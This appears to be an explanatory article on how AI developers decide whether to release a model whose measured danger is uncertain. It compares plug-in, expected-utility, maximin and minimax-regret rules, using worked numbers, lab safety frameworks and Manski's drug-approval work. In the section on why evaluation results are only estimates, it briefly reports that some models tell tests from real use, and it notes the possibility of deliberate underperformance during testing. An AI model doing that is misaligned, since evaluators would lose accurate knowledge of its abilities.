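# Deciding whether to release an AI model when its measured danger is uncertain: point estimates, expected utility, maximin and minimax regret

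## The release decision and the four rules

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide whether to release it, release it with safeguards or only to selected users, or hold it back. For the most capable models, this decision depends partly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The results are estimates and can be badly wrong.

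A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is can use one of four rules from decision theory to decide whether to release it. It can act as if its best estimate were exactly right (the plug-in rule). It can choose the action with the best average outcome, weighting each possibility by its probability (expected utility). It can choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad (maximin), or the action whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest (minimax regret). These rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same test result.

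### From test score to release

Developers try to decide in advance which abilities would call for action. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps from testing a model to releasing it. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools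 available in 2021. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development too if it reaches Critical.

Nobody can test for the High threshold directly, since that would mean giving novices the model and seeing whether any of them built a weapon. OpenAI therefore measures proxies. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. For its automated tests, the company decides in advance which scores, called "indicative thresholds", will lead it to suspect that the model has crossed the real threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, it can order slower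 and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

Staff then compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel considers both the scores and the soundness of the tests when judging whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the panel considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The panel then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with strengthened protections after judging that it met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August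 2026.

Anthropic used to tie release more closely to capability. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could deploy a model that was far enough below the next threshold, or one that had passed it with the required safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but the company replaced this scheme in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still lists thresholds but concedes that it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed them. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated officer normally make the final decision. This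 process has fewer mechanical steps than the old one, so more depends on how those two people treat an uncertain estimate.

### Why the result is an estimate

The release decision depends on the risk parameter θ, which in the simplest case is the probability that releasing the model leads to a catastrophe. Tests yield a score rather than a measurement of θ, and inferring θ from that score can go wrong in several ways.

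One source of uncertainty is chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a hard hacking task in 2 of 20 attempts. The natural estimate of its success rate is 10%, but a 90% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 28%. Laboratory studies and expert trials come closest to testing the real threat, but they are expensive, so small samples are a persistent problem.

Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. Doing so is called elicitation, and it depends on the prompts, tools and surrounding software that testers supply. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, put better supporting software around the same model, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt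 and all of them when allowed several. The first result had reflected the testers' method as much as the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, using the best tools it has, and still regards the result of any one round as a lower bound.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as described in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A model that deliberately does worse when tested would make the lower bound even lower.

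Test results can also be a poor guide to how dangerous a model would be in use. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set can be expected to answer about 60% of similar questions, Barnett and Thiergart point out, but that does not establish how well it would carry out a real attack. According to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the same International AI Safety Report found that tests before deployment do not always predict behaviour afterwards. If testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, it will look safer than it is. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because one that does well on written laboratory questions may be little help to a novice doing the lab work. Even a perfect measure of ability would not show how many people want to misuse the model or how often the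 safeguards would stop them.

### Errors that more data will not fix

A bigger sample would reduce only some of these difficulties. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains the distinction between sampling error and identification problems, which Tjalling Koopmans formalised in 1949. Sampling error comes from observing only some of the cases, and it shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem remains however large the sample gets, and only a different kind of data or an added assumption can reduce it.

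In the hacking example, 200 successes in 2,000 attempts would still give an estimate of 10%, but with less sampling error, so the 90% interval would narrow to roughly 9% to 11%.

A hypothetical trial illustrates an identification problem. Volunteers attempt a laboratory task with a model's help. A fifth of them drop out, and 10% of those who finish succeed. The share of all volunteers who could have succeeded is between 8% (0.8 × 10%), if every dropout would have failed, and 28%, if every dropout would have succeeded. The range is as wide as the share of missing outcomes, a general result that Manski published in 1989, so recruiting more volunteers would not narrow it if the dropout rate stayed the same.

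Researchers often assume that the people who left resemble the people who stayed, which here replaces the range with a single estimate of 10%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. Under what he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

Weak elicitation and the gap between the test and the real world are also identification problems. Running the same poor prompt a million times gives a precise estimate of the model's score with that prompt, but not of θ. Someone deciding whether to release the model could mistake a narrow confidence interval around the test score for knowledge of θ, when the interval is narrow only because there were many attempts.

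An evaluation should therefore report a range for θ, called the uncertainty set, which contains all the values that the evidence does not reject. If chance is the only source of error, a 90% confidence interval can serve as this set, though the procedure that generates such intervals misses the true value about one time in ten. If identification problems remain, the set is wider, and its width depends on which assumptions the analyst is prepared to defend.

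### Actions, states and payoffs

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of actions, states and payoffs. The actions are the developer's options, such as release and hold. The states are the ways the world might be, and for a release decision each state is a possible value of θ. The payoff w(a, θ) is a number for how good the result is if the developer takes action a and the true state is θ. It can count lives, money, scientific benefits or anything else the decision-maker cares about, as long as they are all put on one scale. The list of states omits possibilities that nobody has thought of, and none of the four rules corrects for this.

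The developer can first rule out any dominated action, meaning one for which some other action does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose a developer considers a restricted release with a vetting scheme so expensive that it would lose money even if the model were harmless, and lose more if the model were dangerous. If holding back yields zero in both cases, it dominates the restricted release, and no belief about θ could make the restricted release the better choice. Nearly all decision theorists accept this step, but it seldom leaves only one action. Releasing is better if θ is low and holding back is better if θ is high, so neither dominates, and the developer needs a rule to choose between them.

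The plug-in rule uses the point estimate, the single value θ̂ that the evidence is taken to indicate:

choose the action a that maximises w(a, θ̂).

The point-estimate rule chooses whatever action would be best if the estimate were true. Economists also call this as-if optimisation, and Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes it as widespread. Researchers often defend it with theorems showing that estimates have good properties as samples grow. An earlier version of the same work, *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), objects that such theorems do not by themselves make the estimate a sound basis for a decision. Real samples are finite, and when there is an identification problem, an estimate can converge to the wrong value.

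Expected utility requires a probability distribution π over the possible values of θ:

choose the action a that maximises the sum of π(θ) × w(a, θ) over all θ.

Under expected utility, the developer weights each payoff by the probability of its state and takes the action with the highest average. If θ is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. The probabilities may be subjective, which is a strength if the developer has reasonable beliefs and a weakness if it has to make them up.

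Maximin needs no probabilities, only the uncertainty set:

choose the action a that maximises the minimum of w(a, θ) over the uncertainty set.

In words, find the worst payoff each action could bring and take the action whose worst payoff is best.

Minimax regret also does without probabilities. Write w*(θ) for the payoff of the best available action when the state is θ. The regret of an action in that state is the gap w*(θ) − w(a, θ), and the rule is:

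choose the action a that minimises the maximum of w*(θ) − w(a, θ) over the uncertainty set.

In words, take the action that can fall least far short of what would have been best.

A small table with invented numbers in arbitrary units illustrates the rules. The payoff is 10 for releasing a harmless model, -6 for releasing a dangerous one, and 0 for holding either back.

| Action | Payoff if harmless | Payoff if dangerous | Worst payoff | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
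|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the tests point to "harmless" and the developer puts the probability of "dangerous" at 30%. Under the plug-in rule, the developer looks only at the harmless column and releases. Under expected utility, it releases because releasing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2 and holding is worth 0. Under maximin, it holds because the worst outcome is −6 if it releases and 0 if it holds. Under minimax regret, it releases because its largest possible regret is 6 if it releases and 10 if it holds.

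Now suppose the loss from a dangerous release is 60 instead of 6. The expected value of release falls to 7 − 18 = −11 and its largest regret rises to 60, so the developer now holds under expected utility and minimax regret, as it did under maximin. Under the plug-in rule, the developer would still release even if the loss were 6 million, because the rule ignores the dangerous case once the point estimate classes the model as safe.

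### Absolute payoffs and missed payoffs

Maximin and minimax regret both guard against a worst case without using probabilities, so people often confuse them. Maximin compares options by their lowest possible payoff, while minimax regret compares them by how far their payoff could fall short of what the best choice would have yielded.

Maximin and minimax regret respond differently if a misfortune that strikes in the harmless state, whatever the developer does, lowers both payoffs in that column of the original table by 20. Releasing now then has a payoff of −10 if the model is harmless and −6 otherwise, while holding has payoffs of −20 and 0. The worst payoff is −10 for releasing and −20 for holding, so a developer using maximin switches from holding to releasing. The misfortune doesn't change how much the developer gains or loses in each state by choosing one action over the other, so the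 regrets and the choice under minimax regret stay the same.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that if every option turns out terribly in one disaster scenario, a planner who minimises the worst cost (maximin, with costs in place of payoffs) will choose whichever option is slightly less bad in that scenario, even if this means giving up large benefits in all the others. Their practical example is electricity supply in Britain, where the future cost of hydrogen infrastructure could sway a worst-cost decision about power stations, even though the decision has no effect on that cost. A developer could face a similar problem if it believed that rival models would do great harm whether or not it released its own.

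Manski compares maximin and minimax regret in a simple case. The payoffs of options A and B are each known only to lie within an interval, any combination of payoffs is possible, and neither option dominates. Under maximin, one chooses the option whose interval has the higher lower end. Under minimax regret, one chooses A if the upper end of B minus the lower end of A is less than the upper end of A minus the lower end of B, which is equivalent to choosing the option whose interval has the higher midpoint. The possibility that an option will turn out very well therefore counts in its favor under minimax regret but not under maximin. There are serious arguments for and against each of the four rules, and some of the best known are thought experiments.

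### Where the rules come from

Expected utility goes back to the 1700s. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions between 1939 and 1950 and studied maximin within it. Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951, objected that considering only worst cases was too pessimistic, and suggested minimax regret instead. Historians usually credit the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans with reaching the same idea independently in 1948. Manski connected these rules to identification problems in 2000 and has since argued for using minimax regret in medicine and public policy.

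### A technical choice and a value judgement

Dominitz and Manski state that decision theory does not rank any of expected utility, maximin and minimax regret above the others. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

Part of the choice is technical. Analysts can work out which values of θ the evidence rejects, whether anyone has a credible basis for a probability distribution, and how often a given rule would lead to serious mistakes. But choosing between maximin and expected utility also requires a value judgment about whether a large enough benefit can make up for a worse worst case, which expected utility allows and maximin does not. Testing the model doesn't help with that judgment. Setting the payoffs also involves values, such as how many units to assign to a delayed medicine relative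 to a pandemic.

Values enter even earlier, when a panel declares whether a model has crossed a threshold. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Here the two mistakes are clearing a dangerous model and restricting a harmless one, and a stricter indicative threshold makes one less likely but the other more likely. Statistical tests set these probabilities by custom, typically at 5% for a false positive and 10% to 20% for a false negative. Manski objects that the theory of testing neither justifies those figures nor accounts for how bad each mistake would be. OpenAI's standard that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk and Anthropic's standard that benefits should justify it also leave open how to weigh the two mistakes, so the executives who approve the release at each company have to decide.

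## A release decision worked through under each rule

Suppose a developer must either release a model to everyone or hold it back. Releasing it brings a benefit B, but with probability θ it also leads to a catastrophe that costs L. Holding it back brings no benefit and no risk. The payoffs are:

release: B − θL

hold: 0

Releasing is better if the risk θ is below the break-even risk, c = B/L. In this illustrative example, the benefit B is $1 billion and the catastrophe's cost L is $1 trillion, so c = 0.001.

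The payoff B − θL already averages over whether the catastrophe happens. The developer doesn't know θ, so maximin and minimax regret protect it against a high θ, not against the catastrophe. The developer could instead have treated "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as the two states. Releasing would then have a worst payoff of −$999 billion and a largest regret of $999 billion, while the largest regret of holding would be $1 billion. Under both rules, the developer would hold back any model that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, and a test result would change that decision only if it ruled the catastrophe out. Treating θ as the state allows test results to affect the decision even when they don't rule the catastrophe out.

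### What each rule compares with the break-even risk

Under the plug-in rule, the developer puts its point estimate θ̂ into the payoff and releases if B − θ̂L is above zero, that is, if θ̂ < c. If its tests found no failures and it took θ̂ to be zero, it would release no matter how large L was.

Under expected utility, the average payoff of releasing is B minus L times the mean of θ, because the payoff is linear in θ. The developer releases if the mean is below c.

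The other two rules use only the ends of the uncertainty set. Call the lower end ℓ and the upper end u, and suppose c lies between them, since otherwise the same action is better at every value in the set. The worst payoff is B − uL for releasing and 0 for holding, so under maximin the developer releases only if u < c. Because we assumed c is below u, the developer always holds.

For minimax regret, the developer compares its two possible mistakes. Releasing is a mistake if θ is above c, and the regret, θL − B, is largest at the upper end, where it is uL − B. Holding is a mistake if θ is below c, and the regret, B − θL, is largest at the lower end, where it is B − ℓL. The developer releases if uL − B < B − ℓL, which rearranges to

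(ℓ + u)/2 < c.

So it compares the midpoint of the set with the break-even risk.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each action by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. Under the Hurwicz rule, the developer releases when hu + (1 − h)ℓ < c, where h is the weight on the worst payoff. In this problem, a weight of 1 gives maximin and a weight of 1/2 gives minimax regret. The match with minimax regret depends on there being only two actions, one of which has the same payoff whatever θ is. Someone who finds maximin too pessimistic and minimax regret not cautious enough could pick a weight in between here, though they would need a reason for choosing it.

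### One estimate, three intervals

Suppose the developer's point estimate of θ is 0.0005, half the break-even risk. It describes its uncertainty with a lognormal distribution whose median is 0.0005, so the logarithm of θ follows a bell curve, and θ is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. A lognormal distribution allows probabilities above 1, but the chance of that here is less than one in ten million.

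The 90% interval might reach a factor of 3, 5 or 10 either side of the median. For a factor k, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(k)/1.645, and the mean of θ is 0.0005 × exp(σ²/2). The four rules then give these decisions:

| 90% interval for θ | Mean | Midpoint | Plug-in | Expected utility | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 3: 0.00017 to 0.0015 | 0.000625 | 0.00083 | Release | Release | Release | Hold |
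| Factor 5: 0.0001 to 0.0025 | 0.00081 | 0.0013 | Release | Release | Hold | Hold |
| Factor 10: 0.00005 to 0.005 | 0.00133 | 0.0025 | Release | Hold | Hold | Hold |

The point estimate is the same in every row, and at that estimate releasing is worth $0.5 billion. In the middle row, the developer could lose up to $1.5 billion by releasing (if θ is 0.0025) or miss out on up to $0.9 billion by holding (if θ is 0.0001), so it holds under minimax regret. The expected payoff of releasing is still positive in that row, at about $0.19 billion, but falls to −$0.33 billion in the bottom row.

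With this estimate and break-even risk, a developer using maximin switches from releasing the model to holding it once the interval widens to a factor of 2. The switch comes at a factor of about 3.7 under minimax regret and about 6.9 under expected utility. Under the plug-in rule, the developer releases the model however wide the interval is.

Wide intervals are realistic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used expert judgments and repeated random simulation to estimate yearly harm in nine scenarios of AI-assisted cybercrime, at three levels of AI capability. The range of estimates widened in almost every scenario as capability rose. If that holds more generally, the choice of rule will matter most for the most capable models.

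### When a distribution changes the decision

In this problem, a developer using expected utility considers only the mean of θ, so the spread around the mean doesn't affect its choice. It would make the same choice if it knew that θ was 0.0008 as it would if it thought θ was equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0015. If it had used the mean as its point estimate, the plug-in rule and expected utility would have agreed in all three rows.

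They disagree at a factor of 10 because the distribution is skewed and the developer used the median as its estimate. The long upper tail raises the mean to 0.00133, while the mode (the most likely value) is only about 0.00007. A team could reasonably call the mean, median or mode its best estimate, though the largest is about 19 times the smallest. Anyone reporting a point estimate of a small risk should therefore say which one it is, and should use the mean for a decision with payoffs like these.

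The spread also matters if the payoff is not linear in θ. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two policies whose results depend on an unknown θ. The first yields exp(θ) and the second yields 29.08 − 3θ, and higher is better. At the point estimate of 3, both yield about 20.1, so a policymaker using the plug-in rule is indifferent. The 90% interval runs from 1.76 to 4.23. Over that range the first policy yields between 5.8 and 68.7, and the second between 16.4 and 23.8. Under maximin the policymaker picks the second, which has the better worst case. Under minimax regret the policymaker picks the first, because its largest regret is about 18, against 52 for the second. With a uniform distribution over the interval, the first also has the higher expected utility, about 25.5 against 20.1, because exp(θ) rises more above the point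 estimate than it falls below it.

The expected harm from releasing a model could follow a similar curve. Suppose a more capable model both makes each attacker more likely to succeed and attracts more attackers, so that expected harm grows with the square of the model's ability. If that ability is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, expected harm is twice as high as if it were known to be 0.1, although the mean ability is the same.

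The spread also matters because the developer may be able to learn more before deciding. A developer that knows θ is 0.0008 gains nothing by waiting. One that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0015 expects to gain $0.2 billion by releasing now. If it could find out the true value first, it would release only in the safer case and expect to gain $0.45 billion, less the cost of the delay and any further tests. Waiting for more data can also be the best choice under minimax regret. In *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), the best rule is to approve a policy if the estimated effect is far enough above zero relative to its standard error, reject it if it is far enough below, and collect more data in between. The width of the middle range depends on the cost of the follow-up study.

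### The confidence level

The 90% level of these intervals is a convention, but it can decide the outcome under maximin and minimax regret. In the factor-3 case, a 99% interval runs from about 0.00009 to 0.0028. Its midpoint is 0.0014, so under minimax regret the developer would hold, even though the evidence is the same.

The table shows the highest confidence level at which the developer would still release:

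| Width of the 90% interval | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 3 | 95% | 70% |
| Factor 5 | 82% | 52% |
| Factor 10 | 65% | 38% |

Someone who wanted a particular answer could often get it by choosing the level after seeing the results.

The confidence level matters for minimax regret only because these intervals are lopsided. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that if the interval extends equally far above and below the estimate, a planner using minimax regret acts on the estimate alone, whatever the confidence level. The interval's midpoint is then the estimate, so minimax regret gives the same answer as the plug-in rule. Intervals for small risks are usually lopsided because θ can't fall below zero but can be many times higher than expected.

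A developer could avoid choosing a level by applying the rules to every logically possible θ, but under maximin it would then never release, because it would take θ = 1 seriously whatever its tests showed. In Wald's original theory, the decision-maker does roughly the same, choosing a plan before seeing the data and judging it by how it would perform in every state. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, find that in a broad class of problems a planner using maximin this way does best to ignore all the data.

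Minimax regret can also go wrong when the planner decides before seeing the data how to act on every possible result. Lim and Park discuss a trial, first described by the economist Jörg Stoye, in which 1,000 patients get an old treatment and 55% recover, while 100 get a new one and 99% recover. Under the best minimax-regret plan, the planner compares how many recoveries each group has beyond half its size. The old treatment has 50 and the new one has 49, so the planner would choose the old treatment despite overwhelming evidence for the new one. Applying minimax regret to a confidence interval after seeing the data avoids this result.

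The interval sometimes misses the truth. Andrews and Chen (2025) calculate how much protection it gives in *Certified Decisions*. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, a safe action has a loss of C, and an upper bound on the loss of a risky action fails with probability at most α. Someone who takes the risky action only when the bound is no higher than C has an expected loss of at most C + α(1 − C).

If losses are measured as a share of the $1 trillion catastrophe, releasing costs θ and holding costs c, the benefit it gives up. The upper end of a 90% interval is too low up to 5% of the time, so α is 0.05 and the guarantee is an expected loss of at most about 0.051, which is 51 times the break-even risk. The guarantee is this weak because it covers the case where catastrophe is certain whenever the upper end is too low. The real figure would probably be much lower, but showing that takes further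 assumptions about the tail. Without them, keeping the possible extra loss to c or less would require an upper bound that is too low only about once in a thousand times. A 90% interval may be good enough for choosing between two similar medicines, but it is a weak basis for accepting a small chance of an enormous loss.

### The prior

Expected utility requires the developer to choose a full probability distribution for θ instead of a confidence level, and different distributions can fit the same interval. For the factor-5 interval, from 0.0001 to 0.0025, the lognormal distribution has a mean of 0.00081, so the developer releases the model. If the developer treats every value in the interval as equally likely, the mean is 0.0013 and it withholds the model. If it treats every value of the logarithm of θ as equally likely, the mean is about 0.00075 and it releases the model. Each of these distributions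 might pass as a neutral way to express ignorance.

Rare possibilities can matter even more. In the factor-3 case, the developer held only under maximin. If it now allows a 1% chance that its testers missed something important and θ is really 0.05, the mean rises from 0.000625 to about 0.0011, and the developer also holds under expected utility. The 90% interval barely moves, because it already leaves out the top 5% of the distribution. Its midpoint is still below 0.0009, so the developer still releases under minimax regret. Expected utility is the more cautious rule in this case, which readers may overlook if they think of minimax regret as a worst-case rule.

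For a new kind of AI risk, nobody has a long record of similar releases for calculating how often a 1% worry turns out to be right. Switching to minimax regret still requires judgement. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Here the scenarios are the two ends of the interval. A developer using any rule other than the plug-in rule should probably publish its decision under several confidence levels or several priors, so that if the decision changes, readers at least know which assumption it rests on.

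### Releasing to some of the users

The developer may also be able to release the model to only some of its users. Suppose it gives access to a randomly chosen share s of them, and both the benefit and the risk are proportional to s. The payoff is then s(B − θL).

If θ is low, the mistake is having left out the share 1 − s, and the largest regret is (1 − s)(B − ℓL). If θ is high, the mistake is having included the share s, and the largest regret is s(uL − B). Raising s reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving for s gives

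s = (c − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

This is how far the break-even risk lies along the interval from its lower end. In the three cases it gives these results:

| Width of the 90% interval | Share released | Largest regret with partial release | Largest regret if the choice is all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 3 | 0.63 | $0.31 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Factor 5 | 0.38 | $0.56 billion | $0.90 billion |
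| Factor 10 | 0.19 | $0.77 billion | $0.95 billion |

Manski shows that if partial release is impossible, the minimax-regret choice is the option that would have received at least half. This is the same as the midpoint rule, so the developer releases in the factor-3 case and holds in the other two. The minimax-regret share is also the Hurwicz weight at which a developer is indifferent between releasing and holding.

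The option of partial release doesn't change what the other rules choose, as long as the payoff is proportional to s. If releasing to one user is worthwhile on average, releasing to all of them is better still, so under expected utility the developer sets s to 0 or 1. The same is true under the plug-in rule and maximin. Expected utility can favour partial release if the decision-maker is averse to risk. Manski (2025) makes this point in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, using a comparison to investors who spread their money over several assets.

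### Manski's proposal for drugs

The formula comes from Manski's work on medical treatment. In one of his hypothetical cases, a new disease called "x-pox" has two possible treatments. One saves everyone who receives it and the other saves no one, but nobody knows which is which. A planner who uses minimax regret gives each treatment to half the population, so half are certain to survive. A planner who maximises the expected number of survivors gives everyone the treatment that seems likelier to work, so either everyone lives or everyone dies. A planner who maximises expected utility but values the logarithm of the survival rate, which makes total loss intolerable, also splits the population, giving a treatment with a 70% chance of working to 70% of people.

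Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, applied the idea to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug. The agency normally makes a yes-or-no decision after trials that are often too short to measure what matters. A trial of a heart drug might measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks. If the FDA wrongly approves a drug, later monitoring may reveal the mistake. If it wrongly rejects one, people stop using the drug and no new evidence is collected, so the mistake is often permanent.

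Manski proposed that use of a drug should grow or shrink with the evidence. In one of his illustrations, patients with a deadly disease live an average of 3.5 of the next 5 years on the standard treatment. Nothing is known about the new drug, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years. Under his formula, (5 − 3.5)/(5 − 0), or 30%, of the first group of patients get the new drug. After a year, 10% of them have died, against 20% on the standard treatment. The possible range for the new drug narrows to between 0.9 and 4.5 years, and the share for the next group is 28%. The share falls, even though fewer patients died than on the standard treatment, because the deaths that did occur on the new drug lower its best possible average. With further results the share rises to 35%, 50% and 98%, and in the fifth year, when the average turns out to be 4.3, everyone gets the drug.

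A national health service could come close to following this rule. Manski suggested that the FDA grant licences letting a company sell a limited quantity for a limited time while longer trials continued. An expert board would set the range of possible effects, and the agency would update the limit as results came in, perhaps yearly. The agency could also restrict which doctors prescribed the drug or which patients received it. The published version of *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2009) presents the scheme as a way to limit problems like those with Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

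The main objection has been that it is unethical to give similar patients different treatments. Manski replies that similar patients would all have the same chance of getting each treatment, and that societies use lotteries for jury service and have used them for conscription. Ordinary medical trials also assign treatments at random when doctors don't know which is better. He acknowledges that treating each group of patients as well as possible in turn may not be the best plan for all the groups together, and the 2007 paper leaves open how the scheme would affect companies' incentives to invent drugs.

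### When a small release carries the whole risk

The formula for s assumes that harm is proportional to access. This is reasonable for most drugs, because a pill harms the person who takes it. It is less reasonable for an AI model, which can help one person harm millions of others. Someone who gets hold of a dangerous capability may also be able to copy it.

In the extreme case, any release, however small, carries the full risk θ, so the payoff of a partial release is sB − θL. Full release brings more benefit at the same risk, so it dominates every partial release, and the developer must again choose between releasing to everyone and releasing to no one. It could still lower its largest expected regret by releasing to everyone with probability s and otherwise holding the model back, since *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that a randomised choice reduces regret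 in the same way as a divided one. But using a weighted coin toss to decide whether to run the full risk would be very hard to justify to the public.

Random partial release also does badly in less extreme cases. Suppose ten would-be attackers are among the users, and any one of them could cause the catastrophe with the model. A developer that releases to a random 37.5% of users, as in the factor-5 case, has a 99% chance of including at least one attacker. It therefore gives up more than 60% of the benefit to remove about 1% of the risk.

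Partial release works much better if the developer can choose users who are unlikely to misuse the model or leak it. Suppose a vetted group would bring 40% of the benefit with 10% of the risk, so that releasing only to that group has a payoff of 0.4B − 0.1θL. The developer can now release to everyone, release to the vetted group, or hold. Under the plug-in rule, it still releases to everyone. Under expected utility, it releases to everyone in the factor-3 case and to the vetted group in the other two. Under maximin, it releases to the vetted group at factors 3 and 5 and holds at factor 10. Under minimax regret, it releases to the vetted group in all three cases. The developer would also have to estimate the 10% figure, which depends on how well the vetting works and how securely the chosen users keep the model.

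## Thought experiments that test the rules

No developer has a long enough record of harmless and catastrophic releases to show which rule works best. Decision theorists have mostly tested the rules on small invented choices, looking for cases where a rule gives a result that people find hard to accept. The best-known case against expected utility involves drawing from an urn, the one against maximin involves taking a plane, and the one against minimax regret involves adding an option that nobody chooses.

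### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Before drawing one ball, a player chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
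| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, put these bets to colleagues around 1960. Most preferred red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they took the bet whose odds they knew, one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

No single probability distribution fits these choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers betting on red to betting on black must think red more likely than black. If the same person prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", they must think black more likely than red, because yellow counts equally towards both bets. Changing how much they value money doesn't remove the contradiction, since there are only two prizes.

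The choices also break the sure-thing principle, part of the system of seven postulates that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven chooses as if maximising expected utility with some probability distribution. Under the sure-thing principle, if two options pay the same in some state, that shared payoff should make no difference to the choice between them. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, and the pairs differ only in that shared payoff. A player who prefers red in the first pair should therefore prefer "red or yellow" in the second.

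Some of Ellsberg's colleagues changed their answers when they saw the conflict, but others kept them. Savage also broke the principle when Ellsberg tested him. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg concluded that such behaviour is deliberate and orderly. Many people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect the worst. Ellsberg called the situations that prompt this "ambiguous".

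How the other rules handle the urn depends on what counts as a state. If the states are the three colours, every bet has a worst payoff of $0 and the two bets in each pair have the same maximum regret, so neither maximin nor minimax regret favours either bet. If the state is instead the number of black balls, which corresponds to θ in the release example, the expected payoff of black ranges from $0 to $67, while red is worth $33 for certain. "Red or yellow" ranges from $33 to $100, while "black or yellow" is worth $67 for certain. Under maximin, the player then makes the usual choices. Under minimax regret, the player is still indifferent, because the midpoint of each range equals the certain value of the other bet in the pair.

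### Maximin over a set of priors, and a smoother rule

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this second way of using maximin a foundation like Savage's. The chooser has a set C of probability distributions instead of one, and the rule is:

choose the action a that maximises the minimum, over all π in C, of the expected utility of a under π.

If C contains one distribution, this is expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, it is ordinary maximin.

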